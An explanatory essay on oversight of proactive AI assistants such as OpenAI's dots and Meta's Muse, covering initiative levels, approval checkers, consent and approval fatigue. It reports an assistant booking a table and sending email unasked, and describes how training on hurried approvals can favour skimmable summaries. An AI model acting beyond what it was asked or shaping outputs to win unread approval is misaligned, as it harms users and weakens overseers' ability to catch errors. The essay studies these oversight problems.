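# Overseeing AI assistants that act on inferred intent without being asked

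## What it means for an assistant to act without being asked

A proactive assistant is an AI system that starts helping without being asked. It reads a person's email, calendar, files and messages, guesses what they want, and acts on that guess. The action may be as small as sending a notification or as large as making a purchase. The guess is the assistant's inferred intent, based on the person's behaviour, records and context rather than on anything they said they wanted done.

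Meta introduced Muse, a consumer assistant of this kind, in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents it calls dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to a "high agency engineer or a chief of staff". A good chief of staff acts on what they think the boss wants and is sometimes wrong, but the boss usually finds out. It is much less clear whether the user of a proactive assistant will find out. This is a question of oversight, meaning the user's ability to notice what the assistant did, judge it, and correct it in time.

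### Requests, vague requests and standing instructions

For example, a freelance illustrator might deliver a magazine cover in March and never bill the client. If an assistant has access to the illustrator's email, calendar and accounts, an invoice might later go out for quite different reasons.

The freelancer might type "invoice the magazine for the March cover". The assistant picks a template, looks up the fee and writes the covering note. It makes choices in doing so, but they all serve a task the freelancer set.

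If the freelancer's message was only "sort out my billing for March", the assistant has to work out whether to include the cover and what the fee was, and it might reasonably ask. But the freelancer still started the task and knows that the assistant is doing something about March billing.

With a standing instruction, the user decides in advance both what the assistant will do and when. If the freelancer once set a rule that on the last day of each month the assistant bills every job marked as finished, it sends the invoice on March 31 without being asked that day.

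An unrequested action is something an assistant does that the user did not ask for, either in that instance or by a standing instruction. For example, an assistant might come across a delivery email, find no matching invoice, and bill the client without any instruction to do so.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the research, draw nearly the same distinction and define it formally. They compare each action with a "task specification", which is what the current request or preset rule lays down. An action is proactive when the system adds something that the specification does not entail, such as an occasion for helping, a moment to start, or a commitment to act on the outside world. The system must also have had a real alternative, which can be silence, and must have chosen based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences. Finally,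 it must aim at a benefit that the user would endorse or that the two share. A timer set by the user is not proactive under this definition, even though it goes off unprompted, because the rule fixed its trigger. Choosing the wording of a requested email is not proactive either.

Under this definition, whether an action is unrequested depends on the instruction. If a user asks for a draft reply and the assistant also sends it, the assistant has taken one requested action and one unrequested action. Vague requests are borderline cases for the same reason. Tang and colleagues allow that an agent can be making a proactive decision when it chooses between carrying out an underspecified request and clarifying it.

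It is hardest to tell whether an action was asked for when a person has given the assistant a goal. Both companies invite people to hand over goals as well as tasks. Once a person has shared a goal, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse helps draw up a plan and "then advances the work on its own". If the freelancer's goal was "keep my finances in order", that gave a reason for the invoice but did not entail billing this client for this job today. A workable test is whether the freelancer could have predicted the action from their own words. If not, the assistant acted on its own initiative, however well the invoice fits the goal.

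People often confuse initiative with autonomy. An assistant takes initiative when it makes an unprompted suggestion, even if it then waits and so has hardly any autonomy. An agent that books an entire trip alone, on request, has a great deal of autonomy but has taken no initiative.

The other is permission. A freelancer who connected an email account and allowed the assistant to send from it has permitted sending but has not asked for this invoice. An action can be fully authorised and still unrequested. Tang and colleagues separate the two by keeping a ledger of permissions, which records the actions the user authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal alters the ledger. A near-certain prediction that the freelancer would say yes does not alter it, even if the freelancer has accepted twenty similar suggestions.

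### Four levels of initiative

An assistant's level of initiative is how far it goes without being asked. Four levels are enough for most purposes, and the unbilled cover can illustrate each one.

| Level | What the assistant does unasked | With the unbilled cover | If the freelancer had agreed to work unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Reads and remembers, shows nothing | Registers a delivery with no matching invoice | A false belief sits in memory |
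| Alert | Tells the user | Mentions that the March cover looks unbilled | The freelancer dismisses the message |
| Prepare | Does the work but stops before it takes effect | Drafts the invoice and leaves it for review | A plausible invoice waits one tap away from the client |
| Execute | Changes something in the outside world | Sends the invoice | The client receives a bill for a favour |

Tang and colleagues use a slightly different set of modes: silent, ask, assist and act. Their "assist" covers both suggestions and drafts. The two are worth separating because the freelancer still has to decide what to bill and why after a suggestion, but only has to approve a finished draft. Asking fits at several levels, since an alert can be phrased as a question.

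The last column of the table is the important case. Suppose the freelancer drew the cover for free, as a favor to an editor launching a new issue with no budget, and they agreed to this over coffee. The records would look the same as if the freelancer had forgotten to bill: a deadline in the calendar, a delivery email, a warm thank-you from the editor, and no invoice, although every earlier cover for the magazine led to one. An assistant that reads all of this correctly will probably conclude that the freelancer forgot. A more capable model would have the same records, and none of the connected apps would show that the freelancer had agreed to work for free.

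This error wastes a few seconds at the lower levels, but at the execute level it causes some embarrassment and could end a working relationship. The invoice can be voided afterwards, but the editor will already have read it.

### What Dots and Muse do unasked

OpenAI's launch announcement includes a version of the invoice story that ends better. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a blog post from a company selling its own workplace assistant, quotes the announcement's account of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. The dot did the observing, alerting and preparing without being asked, and left the decision to execute to him.

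Each dot has its own cloud computer with a web browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. When its user is not working with it, the dot searches the connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that dots have read-only tools for this background work. These tools can open an email or a calendar entry but cannot send or change one, so a dot cannot use them to act on a mistaken conclusion, for example by billing someone.

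Other controls apply when a dot goes further. Users can write Custom Rules that block specific actions or require approval for them, and some jobs, such as changing a password, are always left to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. In a launch demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, looks at the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot then waits for approval before placing the order.

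OpenAI's newer examples follow this pattern. On December 2, 2026, the company opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now sells for $300 less. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request after the user approves. But OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what a dot can do on its own, and that they can review its work, redirect it or pause it. How often a dot reaches the execute level without approval therefore depends partly on its settings, and two people using the same product may see quite different levels of initiative.

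Users also have to do very little to start this. The reporter Sabrina Ortiz, who had been sceptical about agents, turned on her dot and began getting notifications about things it had spotted, without giving it any further input. She was delighted with the results (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The same article describes a new activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect background tasks, and a wallet feature for US Plus subscribers that completes purchases with their approval.

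Meta built the checking into the architecture. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that holds both the agent and the person's data. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but apart from Muse at the system level, and nothing that Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. An outward action accordingly goes through these steps:

1. Muse proposes the action.
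2. Sentinel allows it, blocks it, or sends it to the user.
3. If it goes to the user, Muse waits for an answer.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that users can give Muse narrow permissions, such as read access without write access, or access limited to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Muse checks with the user before taking sensitive actions, which Meta says include sending an email and making a purchase, but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. It also shows the user a complete record of what it has done and what it plans to do.

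Muse does plenty within these limits without being asked. It makes suggestions and acts on details that a person mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta promotes memory in its later models too. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Muse Wonder models of October 2026 as helping agents remember details and work through complex tasks. An agent that remembers more has more information to base its guesses on, which can be good or bad.

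Muse would have to ask before emailing the mistaken invoice, as would a dot with cautious settings. The freelancer would see the draft, remember the coffee, and decline. Sentinel alone might not have caught the mistake. A checker of this kind can stop an agent from exceeding its permissions or leaking data, but this invoice goes to a real client from an account that may send email, and Sentinel, like the assistant, has no information about the coffee. The protection depends on the freelancer reading the request properly. Meta's executives acknowledged this weakness when they told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. That is one reason to let authorised, lower-risk tasks through without a prompt, so the design relies on some actions going ahead without anyone checking them first.

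### Why a missing request matters

A freelancer who asks an assistant to send an invoice knows roughly what it should say and when it should go out. They will probably glance at the copy, and will wonder what happened if none arrives. Because they wanted the invoice sent, they already have a reason to check it and something to compare it against, without any extra effort.

A freelancer who hasn't requested an invoice isn't expecting one, so they must discover that it exists before they can find and correct a mistake in it. The audit trail records the invoice, but the freelancer has no particular reason to check it on an ordinary day, so the editor may well be the first person to notice.

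Users are more likely to notice problems with actions they requested, but the difference is one of degree. A user who asks for forty invoices can easily miss the one that is wrong, and some unrequested actions are obvious, such as the delivery of a dinner the user didn't order. An assistant can also send a message after acting, which makes up for the user not expecting the action, as long as the user reads it. How well the hundredth message does this, after ninety-nine that needed no response, is an empirical question.

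Acting without being asked also affects what the assistant learns from the user's response. Tang and colleagues count ignoring an action as feedback, alongside accepting, rejecting, correcting and undoing it. After a requested task, silence is at least weak evidence of satisfaction, since the user was probably looking. After an unrequested action, silence could mean that the user was satisfied or never knew about it. A system that treats silence as satisfaction will become more confident in a guess that nobody checked, and may also charge the user for the next unrequested action.

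### Four conditions for oversight

Letting an assistant act first and relying on the user to catch its errors is reasonable only to the extent that four conditions hold.

1. The guess is right often enough, given what a wrong one costs.
2. The user notices when it is wrong. The measure of this is the notice rate, the share of wrong actions that the user detects before the harm is done.
3. The user goes on checking after a long run of success. The failure here is complacency, which means checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants.
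4. The user can undo the mistake in time. A reversible action is one whose effects the user can fully undo at small cost, which an archived email usually is and a sent invoice is not.

The conditions depend on each other, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose an assistant takes *N* unrequested actions a year and is right in a share *p* of them. The user notices a share *n* of the wrong ones, and can still undo a share *u* of those. The number of mistakes that go uncorrected is then

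*N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *n* × *u*).

Suppose an assistant takes 200 actions a year and gets 97% of them right, so it makes six mistakes. If the user notices half of them and can undo four in five of those, about 3.6 mistakes a year go uncorrected. If the assistant improves to 98%, it makes only four mistakes. But if the improvement reassures the user, who then notices only one in ten, about 3.7 go uncorrected, and the user is no better off even though the assistant makes a third fewer mistakes.

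Checking might not decline so steeply. At 99% accuracy, the assistant would make only two mistakes in the year, so the user would be better off even without checking anything, if those two were no worse than the mistakes they replaced.

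## The case for acting first within set permissions

An assistant that acts first can catch things the user has forgotten. If the illustrator did forget to bill for the March cover, an assistant that only answers requests will never send the invoice, because the person who would have to ask is the person who forgot. Such failures are hard to count because nothing records an invoice that was never sent, whereas a wrongly sent one appears in the activity log. The formula for uncorrected mistakes also leaves out useful actions the assistant never took, since it counts only wrong actions.

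In broad terms, people who build and study proactive assistants argue that users often do not know what to ask for, and that deadlines pass while they work it out. In their view, an assistant that checks with users about everything leaves them with the work, so users should limit what the assistant can access, review the few steps that could do real harm, and let it take the other steps without asking.

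### Help that people did not know to ask for

To get help from an ordinary chat assistant, a person has to notice a problem, copy the relevant material into the chat and describe what they want. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, tried to remove those steps for programmers. They built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the code a person is writing and offers suggestions unprompted, such as a bug fix or a missing test. It offers nothing while the person is typing. After five idle seconds, it can show three one-line suggestions that expand into more detail, and it then waits at least 20 seconds before showing more. If the code produces an error, it responds at once.

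The researchers recruited 65 students. Each spent 20 minutes with a plain chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. The Suggest version worked as described above. The Suggest and Preview version added a button that showed how a suggestion would change the person's code, and the person could accept or revert the change. The Persistent Suggest version waited only five seconds between batches, showed five suggestions instead of three, and lacked the prompts that steered the other versions towards useful kinds of help. The tasks included extending the code for an online store and working with unfamiliar software packages.

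| Version | Test cases passed, compared with plain chat | Participants who preferred it to plain chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest | 18% more | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview | 12% more | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | 12% more | 47% |

All three versions produced statistically significant gains in output, but their margins of error overlap too much to rank them. Participants also tested their work more. On the tasks where testing mattered most, 33% wrote automated tests with proactive help, compared with 13% with plain chat, even though the instructions asked for tests in both cases. One participant said the assistant had raised things they "didn't know to ask for", such as spelling errors. Others liked catching mistakes before building more code on top of them.

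But the proactive versions could see the participant's code and the plain chat could not, which probably explains some of the gain. One participant called the plain chat "pretty useless" for this reason. Comparing Suggest with Persistent Suggest better isolates the effect of initiative, because both could read the code. The extra initiative in Persistent Suggest roughly halved the share of people who preferred the assistant and did not increase output. Participants found Persistent Suggest distracting.

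No version changed anyone's code until the person accepted the change, so the study supports alerts and drafts but has no bearing on the execute level. The same is true of the general point that people may not know what to ask. Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK today* that his dot had already spotted something he had completely missed. He benefited from being told about it. The illustrator who forgot an invoice also needs to be told, and a message would do that as well as sending the invoice would.

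### Why not approve everything?

Alerts and drafts still leave the user with a lot to read and approve. Microsoft's engineers make this complaint after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in companies' cloud systems. If every meaningful action needs approval, they write, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time", so the agent has changed the interface without reducing the person's burden.

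The engineers still want a person to review irreversible actions with serious consequences. For other actions, they prefer to enforce limits outside the agent's control, so that a forbidden action fails. The agent runs its code in an isolated virtual machine. When it has to log in, instead of the real credential it receives a substitute that works once, for one destination and one approved operation.

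They are also building a separate checker that scores each action on what it does, what it affects, and how strong the evidence for it is. Restarting a disposable test machine that has clearly stopped responding could go ahead without human review. The same command would wait for a person to review it if it targeted a critical system or was based on a check that never ran.

This is the best statement of the case for letting an agent act within limits, but Microsoft has not yet fully put it into practice. In production, the agent can read freely, but a human must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. The engineers describe the risk scoring as the least settled part of their design.

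They also concede that neither the walls nor the single-use credentials "prevents an authorized action from being wrong". Limits on access cap the damage from a bad guess but don't make the guess more accurate. The evidence check is more promising for a case like the unbilled cover. A strict checker would look for an agreed fee, find none, and block the invoice, but it would also block many invoices that the illustrator did want sent.

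### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The best precedent for unrequested action comes from fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged plane into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious from the force of a turn. *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, cites Air Force figures attributing 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

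Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, called "Two recover" over the radio and could do nothing else. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. O'Sullivan did not know at first whether the student had woken up or the aircraft had recovered automatically. They worked it out from the cockpit recording after the flight.

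The aircraft had saved itself, using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, studied the engineers behind it. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied its test pilots. Together they describe a sequence like this:

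1. The system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path forward and compares that path with the ground ahead.
3. If it detects a possible collision, two arrowheads appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display and move towards each other. The pilot can still pull up unaided.
4. If the pilot has not done so by the time the arrowheads meet, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
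5. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is out of danger.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings were prone to false alarms, did nothing for an unconscious pilot, and relied on the pilot to recognise the danger and fly the right manoeuvre. According to Niedober and colleagues, a Pentagon safety study of fighter and attack aircraft had found by 2006 that crashes into the ground were as frequent as before, despite numerous ground warning systems.

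Better warnings could not have solved the problem, because any warning early enough to help would have annoyed pilots. To find out when a takeover would be annoying, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety. Pilots considered an intervention a nuisance if it came more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. But even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and start a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come at least half a second before pilots would welcome it.

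An automatic pull-up needs no reaction time and can start within the last 1.5 seconds. The engineers used that margin to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted manoeuvre.

The designers also gave the system three rules in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, avoid collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version, explains why avoiding collisions comes last. If the system cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, it shuts itself off, since a mistaken manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground. And if it keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will turn it off and lose its protection. So when the system cannot be sure that there is a danger or that it would help, it does nothing. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes as a result. Pilots can also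 override the system or switch it off.

Development began in 1984, but the Air Force did not start fitting the system to its F-16 fleet until September 2014. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, uses the delay as an example of distrust of automation leading to deaths. But the delay had other causes too. Money ran out in 1996, and test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that some decision-makers still thought good pilots don't crash.

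The system has performed well since then. In testing, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months of entering service, the first during a steep strafing attack. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. The FAA VAIL Project reports that in the more than eight years after installation, the F-16 had no crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent. The US Navy will fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

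Pilots also came to accept Auto-GCAS, though Lyons told Air University that at first they did not really like the idea of giving up full control. When researchers later asked test pilots how much automation they would accept in the system, 65% chose level seven of ten, at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. These pilots had helped to develop the system, so others might be less keen. Three of the 15 test pilots also said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably.

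### What a personal assistant lacks

Auto-GCAS is designed for one narrow goal that every pilot shares, which is to avoid hitting the ground. The illustrator wants to be paid and to keep the editor's goodwill, and nobody else can say which matters more for the March cover. Some errands are closer to the pilot's case, but an assistant with access to a person's whole email account will mostly deal with goals that conflict or that the person has never put into words.

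Auto-GCAS also has a measurable trigger. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a map to calculate the time left to avoid the ground, and engineers can test that calculation repeatedly. An assistant has no comparable way to measure whether a user forgot to send an invoice or did the work as a favour.

The pilot also regains control within seconds, with the aircraft safer than before and nothing to undo. An assistant can stop just as quickly, but the email it sent stays in the editor's inbox. A conscious pilot would almost certainly notice a 5 g pull-up, whereas a user may not notice what an assistant has done unless it reports it.

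Time matters at least as much as any of these. Auto-GCAS acts without asking because any question that left the pilot time to answer would come too early. The illustrator's invoice can wait until the evening, so the assistant can ask about it. The risk of missing a deadline is a good reason for an assistant to speak up early, but it justifies acting first only when the chance will disappear before the user can answer, such as when a free cancellation period ends while the user is asleep. Even then, the assistant needs to be fairly sure that the user wants to cancel.

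Designers of personal assistants can still copy a good deal from Auto-GCAS. They can have the assistant do nothing when the evidence is weak, rank staying out of the way above being helpful, and measure what annoys people. Chen and colleagues chose their delays of five and 20 seconds after trials with just four people, and their main experiment showed how much users disliked a shorter wait.

The price-match refund on the television is about as close as a personal assistant gets to the fighter pilot's situation. Nearly everyone would want the money, the price difference is easy to check, and the user could probably withdraw the claim, but OpenAI's dot still waits for approval.

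## The case for asking first, and the doubt that asking is enough

One reason for a dot to wait for approval before it claims a refund is that the purchase and the shop account are the user's, so the user should decide. A sceptic might doubt that waiting helps much if the user taps "approve" without reading. In practice, these two concerns lead to different requests, though people often treat both as calls for more human control. Someone who cares mainly about consent wants the assistant to ask more often, while someone who doubts that people can judge what they approve may want fewer, better questions.

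### A good guess is not permission

On the consent view, an assistant needs the user's agreement before each unrequested action that affects anyone or anything outside the user's files. It can read and draft freely, but it has to ask before it sends, buys, books or cancels anything.

Suppose the assistant correctly guesses that the illustrator forgot to bill for the March cover. The illustrator may still not want this invoice sent. They might prefer to wait until the editor has confirmed the next commission, or to put two jobs on one bill. The invoice also goes out in the illustrator's name, so the editor will take its timing and tone as the illustrator's choice. If it causes offence, the illustrator has to apologise and may lose the client. The argument for asking first is that the illustrator should decide whether to send the invoice because they answer for it.

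Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, argues in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026) that consumer assistants should ask before acting. She writes that permission to read an inbox "should not automatically become permission to send emails in your name", and she wants independent testers to confirm that assistants do ask. One of her examples is the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table without being asked, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee.

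Vogel's other main example is more revealing because nothing went wrong. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without asking her. Stanton called the email innocuous, but Vogel still counts it as a breach of trust.

Whether Vogel is right depends on why consent matters. It might matter only because users know things their assistants don't, such as what the illustrator agreed to over coffee. In that case consent would matter less as models improved, an accurate enough assistant could act without it, and Stanton had little to complain about. But if people also have a right to decide what goes out under their name, Stanton had reason to complain however good the email was, and better models wouldn't change that.

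### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight", a position that either side of this dispute could accept.

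The details of OpenAI's Model Spec are closer to the consent view. OpenAI wants its models to infer what people intend, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform those inferences. But OpenAI limits what a model may do with what it infers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage describing two failures: following instructions only literally, which is no use in cases the user didn't anticipate, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's.

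OpenAI says the model may consider what the user would think on reflection, and may raise it, but may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also check with the user when it sees a new opportunity they might want. An unbilled cover would be one such opportunity.

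OpenAI's guidance on side effects is looser. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI asks the model to balance finishing the task quickly and effectively against taking fewer irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the objective, and avoiding bad surprises. A model might weigh these considerations and decide to send the invoice.

In the October revision, OpenAI also moved the side-effect rules from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, though it may make little practical difference. For a proactive assistant, the requirement for an explicit instruction matters more than the change of level. Context and history can override guidelines, the weakest rules in OpenAI's scheme, but not user-level rules. So even after twenty approved invoices, the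 assistant can't assume the illustrator has stopped caring about side effects until the illustrator says so.

All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company concedes in the new edition that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. In March OpenAI gave several reasons, including that training can lag behind revisions and can never cover every situation.

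Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), Anthropic stresses user control over agents, with the user giving input at the start and the agent coming back to the user when it needs to. Neither helps much with the March cover. The illustrator gave no input about an invoice they never thought of, and an agent that checks in when it is unsure would have no reason to do so, because the records all support the same conclusion.

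### Does asking make unrequested help more welcome?

Asking first might at least seem more polite. Psychologists have found that unrequested help from other people can feel like a comment on one's competence. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, looked for the same reaction to AI. They ran two experiments in which full-time workers in the United States read a short scenario and imagined themselves in it. The main measure was self-threat, the sense that one's positive view of oneself might be harmed. Participants rated five statements, such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

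In the first experiment, 761 participants (after exclusions) imagined preparing a client presentation with a consulting team. Some asked either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor for help, while others received a message from one of them offering it unprompted. Participants who received an unprompted offer from ChatGPT felt more threatened than those who had asked it for help, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also said they were less willing to accept the help and less likely to use the tool in future.

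Taylor's unprompted offer raised people's sense of threat by about 0.8 standard deviations, far more than ChatGPT's did, because people felt so little threat when they had asked Taylor. The two unprompted offers were about equally threatening. People were less comfortable asking ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute to norms of give and take that apply between colleagues and may not extend to software.

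The second experiment, which the researchers preregistered, tested directly whether asking helps. Its 571 participants imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, they requested help. In another, the add-on offered to work on ideas and asked whether to proceed. In the third, it said it had used their data to make a draft presentation, which it attached. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

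| Scenario | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help | Likelihood of future use | Expected benefit to performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person asked for help | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 | 5.52 |
| Add-on offered and waited | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 | 5.27 |
| Add-on had already made a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 | 5.38 |

Unrequested help raised threat by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, whether it was offered first or given without asking. Average threat was slightly lower when help was given without asking, but the difference was not statistically significant. Harari and Amir conclude that a confirmation step may not be enough to make unrequested help welcome.

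This weakens the argument that assistants should ask first because users will feel better about it, but it weakens the consent argument much less. The add-on's unrequested work was a draft that nobody else saw, so the experiment compared an offer with the prepare level and did not test the execute level. Participants might have reacted quite differently if the add-on had emailed the presentation to the client.

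The results also call for caution because participants imagined a single encounter and reported only what they intended to do. The researchers argue that threat lowered willingness, and their statistical model fits that account. But participants rated both in the same questionnaire, so a general dislike of the tool could have raised their threat ratings and lowered their willingness ratings. The students Chen and colleagues studied actually used a proactive assistant, and most preferred it to plain chat, so help that sounds presumptuous in a scenario may seem less so when it fixes a bug.

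Harari and Amir suggest several ways to soften the threat, such as having the assistant increase its initiative gradually and praise the user's work before proposing changes.

### Permission given in advance

People who favour initiative rarely reject consent, but they think a user can give it once for a whole class of actions. OpenAI takes this approach with dots, and employers do the same when they let a chief of staff send letters they haven't read. Being asked is also hardest on the people who have the least time to answer. Vogel herself grants that a personal agent can be transformative for people stretched by demanding jobs, caregiving or a disability.

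The burden of asking first depends on how many questions the user has to answer. The 200 unrequested actions a year in the earlier example would mean about four questions a week, which most people could manage. An assistant that took 20 such actions a day would ask about 7,300 questions a year, and few people would think about each one.

The weak point of advance permission is that it can cover actions the user didn't have in mind. Suppose the illustrator has allowed the assistant to send invoices to regular clients whenever it sees fit. Taken literally, that includes an invoice for the March cover, but the illustrator was surely thinking of paid work, not a favour to an editor with no budget. A defender of initiative can reply that anyone who delegates accepts some mistakes, which seems fair for the kinds of mistakes the user could foresee. Researchers could test how often users foresee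 such mistakes by showing them a list of what their assistant did under a broad permission and asking which items they had expected the permission to cover.

### Can people judge what they approve?

A consent rule is a safeguard only if the person answering can tell a good action from a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that agents make people worse at telling the difference.

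Agents are useful because nobody has to specify each step. For the same reason, nobody can list and test every sequence of steps in advance, so someone has to check the agent while it runs. Developers leave this job mostly to the user, who is also trying to get something done. The user would have to follow the agent's plan, the tools it chose and the data it passed between them, and judge each step as an expert would. But the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. It also keeps asking for approval, which leads to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many have been harmless.

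Breaks and fewer prompts could relieve that kind of tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a slower loss, which they trace to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As they summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation fade. Because the system handles the routine cases, the operator gets less practice and has less reason to follow what is going on. The operator still has to step in for the rare and difficult cases, despite being least prepared for them.

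After an assistant has handled all the billing for two years, the illustrator may no longer remember what the magazine usually pays or how to bill a client abroad. If the assistant then proposes a fee that is too low, the illustrator will probably approve it. Bainbridge's argument about loss of skill applies less well to the favour, where the problem is lack of attention. The illustrator can remember agreeing to work for free without any billing skill, as long as they read the request and think of the editor.

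Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval, and a tired user approves quickly, especially when a summary is fluent and confident. If developers count that approval as success, training can favour summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next user check even less. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. It is worse than the problem with silence, because an unread approval looks like a considered one.

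The paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment, and some of its claims have stronger evidence than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research closely relevant to approval, in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. They call this initial evidence, and it is only distantly related to an illustrator's ability to spot a wrong invoice. They describe the training loop as a potential mechanism, and it is plausible. Most of the research concerns work that people had asked an AI to do, so the effect on people overseeing unrequested actions could be larger or smaller.

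### What developers and employers would have to change

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make approval take some effort again. A developer could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them at an important moment what assumption their approval rests on. An agent could also present several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject.

For the March cover, the usual prompt would be a finished invoice and a button to send it. In this style, the assistant might first ask, "What did you agree to charge for the March cover?" The illustrator would have to think back to the coffee and would answer "nothing". This would take perhaps ten seconds longer and would give the assistant the fact it lacks.

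Nobody would put up with that for every action, and Mitchell and colleagues don't propose it. They treat the user's attention as scarce. They would let an agent act without approval within set limits, have software check whatever needs no human judgement, and group related actions so that a person can review them together. Microsoft's engineers want much the same. On this point, the doubt about human oversight supports letting agents take some initiative rather than making them ask every time.

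Mitchell and colleagues ask employers to train staff to read AI output critically, have them regularly do the underlying task without AI, schedule breaks, and rotate reviewers. They also want employers to stop rewarding volume of output and to bar anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. An employer could check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors and seeing who catches them, or by tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance.

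Almost none of the measures in this second list work for a personal assistant. The illustrator has no employer to arrange a rota or a second reviewer, and is also the person who benefits when the invoice goes out. The remaining measures are up to the developer, who has a commercial reason not to adopt them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

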